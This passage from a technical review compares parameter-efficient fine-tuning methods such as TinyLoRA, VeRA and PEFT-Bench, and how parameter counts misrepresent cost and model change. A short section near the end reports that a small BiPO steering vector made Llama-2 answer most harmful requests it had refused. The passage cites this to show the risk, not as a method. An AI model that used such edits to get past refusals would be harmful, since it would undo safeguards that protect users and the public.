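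Researchers also use the count to find out how small a change can be and still produce a behaviour. To measure a task's intrinsic dimension, they train only d numbers, which a fixed random matrix turns into a change to all the model's weights. They look for the smallest d that reaches, by convention, 90% of the score from full fine-tuning. The figure of 896 for RoBERTa-base mentioned earlier was measured this way, and *VeRA* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2023) cites it as a reason to look for a smaller LoRA.

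Intrinsic dimension describes the task and the model, and has little to do with how much compute or memory training needs. The random matrix used to measure it for RoBERTa-base would have 112 billion entries if written out in full, 896 times the number of weights in the model.

### Reasoning with 13 trainable parameters

The smallest counts so far come from Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their method, TinyLoRA, starts from the singular value decomposition of each frozen weight matrix W, which writes the matrix as a sum of simple parts ranked by strength. Keeping the r strongest parts gives three frozen matrices, U, Σ and V. The adapted matrix is

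W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

where each P is a fixed random r × r matrix and only the u numbers v₁ to vᵤ are trainable. All the weight matrices in the model can use the same u numbers, and u is then the total count. The main experiments used r = 2.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 7,500 GSM8K training problems. They used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score better than the rest. They also ran ordinary supervised training for comparison.

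| GSM8K accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| 13 parameters | 91% | 83% |
| 120 parameters | 95% | 84% |

It is unclear how much these runs improved the model. Morris and colleagues give the untrained model's accuracy as 76% in this comparison, but as 88.2% in a second set of results, where they copied the baseline from another paper. In the second set, training 13 parameters raised accuracy to 91.8%, a gain of 3.6 points rather than 15. If 88.2% is also the right baseline for the first set, supervised training made the model worse at both sizes.

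The second set gives a broader picture. The researchers trained on harder problems and averaged accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | 13 or 16 parameters | 196 or 252 | 392 or 504 | All parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 37.1 | 45.0 | 46.1 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 54.4 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2 | not listed | 43.7 | 52.8 | 59.5 |

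With 196 trainable parameters, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct achieved 87% of the gain from full fine-tuning, while Qwen2.5-7B-Math achieved only 29%. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same accuracy, and barely improved with fewer than five. One possible reason, according to Morris and colleagues, is that Qwen saw similar problems during pretraining. They also suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs and that training mostly changes its style, for example by making it write longer solutions.

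The number of parameters a task needs therefore depends on the base model and the training objective as well as the task. A count from a reinforcement-learning run on Qwen can't fairly be compared with one from a supervised run on Llama. All these results are about mathematics, and Morris and colleagues warn that they may not carry over to fields such as science or creative writing.

Training so few parameters still took a lot of compute. Each run made three passes through GSM8K with four answers per problem, so the full model generated 90,000 answers per run, whether it had 13 trainable parameters or 13 million. The researchers also tried seven learning rates with three random seeds each, for a total of 21 runs per adapter size.

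TinyLoRA's trainable-parameter count leaves out the adapter's frozen parameters. *How Low Can You Go* (2026), a later paper that also uses TinyLoRA, reports that a rank-1 LoRA on Qwen2.5-7B has about 2.5 million parameters. At r = 2, TinyLoRA's frozen U and V matrices have the same shapes as the matrices in a rank-2 LoRA, so an adapter with 13 trainable parameters also computes with about 5 million frozen ones.

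### Lowering the count without lowering the work

VeRA reduces the count in a similar way. It keeps LoRA's structure but replaces the trained matrices A and B with random ones that stay frozen and are the same in every layer. Training fits only two vectors, d and b, for each adapted weight matrix W:

Wx + b ⊙ B(d ⊙ Ax)

The vector d has r entries, and b has one entry for each output coordinate. An engineer doesn't have to store A and B, because a random number generator can recreate them from a short seed. This comparison uses RoBERTa-base and applies both methods at rank 256 to two matrices in each layer. The last row is calculated from the matrix sizes.

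| RoBERTa-base, rank 256 | LoRA | VeRA |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable parameters | 9,437,184 | 24,576 |
| Stored size | 36 MB | 96 KB |
| Multiplications per token in the adapters, forward pass | 9.44 million | 9.46 million |

VeRA trains 384 times fewer parameters, and the file shrinks by the same factor, but the forward pass takes slightly more arithmetic. The backward pass skips the gradients for A and B, which removes about a third of the adapter's own training arithmetic. Activation memory may not fall at all, because the gradient for b depends on the vector that b multiplies. That vector is as long as the layer's output, and the GPU has to keep it for every token.

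Kopiczko and colleagues compared rank-1,024 VeRA with published scores for rank-8 LoRA on GLUE, using RoBERTa-base. VeRA had about seven times fewer trainable parameters but, by the same calculation, required 128 times as much adapter arithmetic. VeRA averaged 85.2 and LoRA averaged 86.6. Nearly all of that gap comes from one task, RTE, where the LoRA run started from a model already trained on a larger, related task. On RoBERTa-large, both methods averaged 87.8. VeRA merges into the weights after training, so the finished model does none of the extra arithmetic.

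VeRA's largest reported reduction in trainable parameters depends on the size of the LoRA baseline, as the figures in *ReFT* do. In instruction tuning of Llama 2 7B, VeRA had 1.6 million trainable parameters and scored 5.08 out of 10 on MT-Bench, while a rank-64 LoRA had 159.9 million and scored 5.19. A rank-1 LoRA on the same matrices would have about 2.5 million, which would reduce the ratio of LoRA's parameters to VeRA's from about 100 to about 1.6.

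Weight tying, which uses the same parameters in several places, also lowers the parameter count. *The Framework Tax* (2023) notes that it can do so without reducing the computation required. For example, sharing one LoReFT function between the opening and closing prompt tokens halves the count but leaves the number of edits unchanged.

Dehghani and colleagues show how much the choice of measure can distort a comparison of whole models. The Universal Transformer reuses the same parameters at every layer, so it looks good when they plot quality against parameter count and worse when they plot it against computation. The Switch Transformer holds many alternative blocks but sends each token through only a few, so it looks poor for its parameter count and good for its computation and speed.

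### Choosing a cost to compare

Dehghani and colleagues conclude that no single cost indicator is enough, but they see one practical use for the parameter count, which is judging whether a model will fit in memory. The trainable count works for this when every parameter is trainable, but not for a ReFT or LoRA adapter, because it leaves out the frozen weights. It also misses the effect of longer inputs. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) observes that these increase computation without changing the number of parameters.

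Lanpouthakoun and colleagues argue that, for services that give each user a separate adapter, researchers should optimise performance relative to serving throughput instead of parameter count. Their measurements support this, since prefill-only and ordinary LoRA have the same parameter count but differed in throughput by up to 87%. The argument is weaker for a company that serves one adapted model, because every adapter that merges into the weights then has the same throughput.

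Lanpouthakoun and colleagues choose LoRA and DiReFT ranks that give roughly equal parameter counts in their main comparison, then measure accuracy and speed directly. This is a reasonable use of the count, since it keeps either method from winning simply because it has more capacity. Dehghani and colleagues warn that matching parameters isn't enough to make a comparison fair, because one model may be much slower.

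In the same paper, Lanpouthakoun and colleagues describe PEFT as a way to reduce the memory footprint of fine-tuning. Moving from full fine-tuning to LoRA does reduce it. For further reductions in trainable parameters, however, Tenison and colleagues call the count "a poor proxy for actual memory footprint", and their IA3 and LARS measurements, described earlier, support this.

A method with few trainable parameters can still use little memory. *Re-Imagining Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports that its method, which edits hidden representations in a model for text and images, used less GPU memory and trained faster than LoRA. The difference may come from the matrix inputs that LoRA has to store, rather than from the number of trained parameters.

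### A benchmark with several costs

Belanec, Pecher and colleagues (2025), in *PEFT-Bench*, tested seven PEFT methods on 27 datasets with Llama 3 8B Instruct and combined quality with three costs in one score. They start from the average performance P and multiply it by a penalty for each cost:

score = P × (1 + p/C₁)⁻¹ × (1 + f/C₂)⁻¹ × (1 + m/C₃)⁻¹

Here p is the number of trainable parameters, f is the extra computation at inference and m is the peak training memory. To scale the penalties, the researchers chose constants of 500 million parameters, 10 trillion operations and 94 GB. Users can also give each penalty an exponent to make it count for more or less.

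The memory column is calculated from the rounded penalties, so its values are approximate.

| Method | Trainable parameters | Average performance | Memory | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LNTuning, which trains normalization scales | 266,240 | 77.8 | 28 GB | 60.19 |
| BitFit, which trains bias terms | 163,840 | 75.3 | 24 GB | 60.10 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 14,680,064 | 80.1 | 28 GB | 60.08 |
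| IA3 | 196,608 | 74.7 | 28 GB | 55.62 |
| Prefix tuning | 34,177,536 | 45.9 | 28 GB | 33.18 |
| Prompt tuning | 409,600 | 50.0 | 42 GB | 29.49 |
| P-Tuning | 53,130,752 | 51.7 | 35 GB | 29.26 |

LoRA trained 75 times as many parameters as IA3 but received the same memory penalty to two decimal places. Prompt tuning, which trains a few artificial input tokens, used the most memory despite having few trainable parameters. Belanec and colleagues saw its memory use spike during the first thousand or so training steps.

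The top three scores differ by only 0.11, and their order depends on how heavily the formula penalises the parameter count. Doubling the first constant to a billion would put LoRA first with a score of about 60.9. Belanec and colleagues also find that LoRA comes first when they give the count less weight.

A separate penalty for trainable-parameter count is hard to justify when the formula already includes memory and inference computation, because the count then mainly adds storage. LoRA's parameters take up about 29 MB at two bytes each, and the formula penalizes this as much as losing 3% of LoRA's performance.

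The quality scores may also favour some methods, because all of them used the same learning rate and had little tuning. On GSM8K, all seven methods scored below the original model's 79.2%, including LoRA at 69.1%. The benchmark doesn't include LoReFT or DiReFT, and its combined score leaves out training time and the cost of serving many adapters.

### How much did the model change?

The number of trainable parameters limits how many independent directions training can move the weights in, but not how far it moves them, so a small count doesn't show that training changed the model only slightly. Under the TinyLoRA formula in *How Low Can You Go*, with rank r and u trainable parameters, one step of the Adam optimizer at learning rate η changes the small matrix between Σ and V by about ηr√u. At the same learning rate, 100 parameters therefore move the weights about ten times as far per step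 as one parameter does. Raising the learning rate tenfold lets the single parameter move them just as far, though only along one fixed direction.

The memorisation experiment in *ReFT*, described earlier, shows that parameter count is only weakly related to how much the output changes. Training 4,097 parameters could make the model reproduce 2,048 tokens of a familiar book, but only about 128 random tokens.

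The random sequence is the better guide to how much new information the edit carried. If its tokens were drawn uniformly from LLaMA's 32,000-token vocabulary, each held about 15 bits, so the 128 tokens held about 1,900 bits, or roughly half a bit per trained parameter. A random sequence as long as the book extract would have held about 31,000 bits.

The edit determined everything the model wrote for that one prompt, so the change in behaviour was about as large as it could be. The experiment didn't test side effects on other prompts, so it can't establish whether such an edit is safe. It does suggest that a very small edit can add little knowledge the model lacks. That limits one kind of risk, such as teaching a model a long set of dangerous instructions it has never seen.

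A small edit can bring out harmful behaviour the model has already learned. The BiPO vector described earlier, with 4,096 numbers, made Llama-2 answer most of the harmful requests it had refused. A regulator or developer who assumed that a low parameter count meant a minor modification would have missed that change.

Some evidence links training fewer parameters to milder side effects. Oldenburg and colleagues tested OLMo-2 1B on eight benchmarks after training it with various methods on general instruction data. On one benchmark, the original model scored 27.2. All methods with up to 2.4 million trainable parameters stayed between 25.1 and 27.7, while those with 3.4 million or more scored 15.3 or less. Rank-8 LoRA, with 6 million, fell to 0.06. The pattern did not hold on another benchmark, where a version of mHC with 8.9 million parameters kept most of the original score and one with 3.4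 million lost about two thirds of it. The methods also differ in design, so their parameter counts may not be the cause.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much a model has changed more directly than parameter count does, by comparing the probabilities that the original and adapted models assign to possible outputs. RLHF commonly uses it to penalise moving away from the reference model. The average divergence can be low even when the model has changed harmfully on a few prompts, so developers also need to test specific behaviours.

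### What a fair comparison would report

Comparisons of adapters for alignment should use the same base model, objective and preference data, and should report costs and results separately.

| Quantity | What to report |
|---|---|
| Quality on the target | Scores at several adapter sizes, with equal tuning budgets, alongside the untrained model and a good prompt |
| Side effects | Changes in unrelated skills, refusals, fluency and answer length, and KL divergence from the original model |
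| Peak memory | Measured use, with the GPU, batch size, sequence length, precision and checkpointing settings |
| GPU-hours | The final run, the search for settings and any preliminary models, each listed separately |
| Data | The number of examples and the work that went into producing them |
| Serving throughput | Tokens per second for one adapted model and for many adapters, with prompt and answer lengths |
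| Stored size | Bytes per adapter, including any output head |

Papers should still report trainable-parameter count alongside stored size, since readers need it to check that the adapters have similar capacity. They should also report how many frozen parameters each adapter uses, because methods such as VeRA and TinyLoRA do most of their arithmetic with those parameters.

Competing methods need equal tuning effort, since one can look efficient only because nobody tried to make the other efficient. Dehghani and colleagues reject claims that one method nearly matches another with much less training compute when researchers tuned the second only for quality, because the second might have done equally well with less compute. The same objection applies to comparisons with a LoRA whose designers chose its rank for accuracy and never tried to minimise its parameters.

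Combining these quantities into one score hides how they are weighted, and the right weights depend on the user. Dehghani and colleagues cite 2019 estimates from NVIDIA and Amazon that inference makes up 80% to 90% of machine-learning workloads. For a widely used model, a small loss of inference throughput can therefore outweigh a large reduction in training compute. A research group that trains many models and serves few of them would care more about training GPU-hours.

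If a paper reports the compute used for hyperparameter search separately, readers can work out the total for their own case. In the RePS experiments, the search used about six times as much compute as training the vectors for 500 concepts. Someone who needed one vector and had to repeat the search would use nearly all their compute on it. For 50,000 vectors, the search would be only about 6% of the total.
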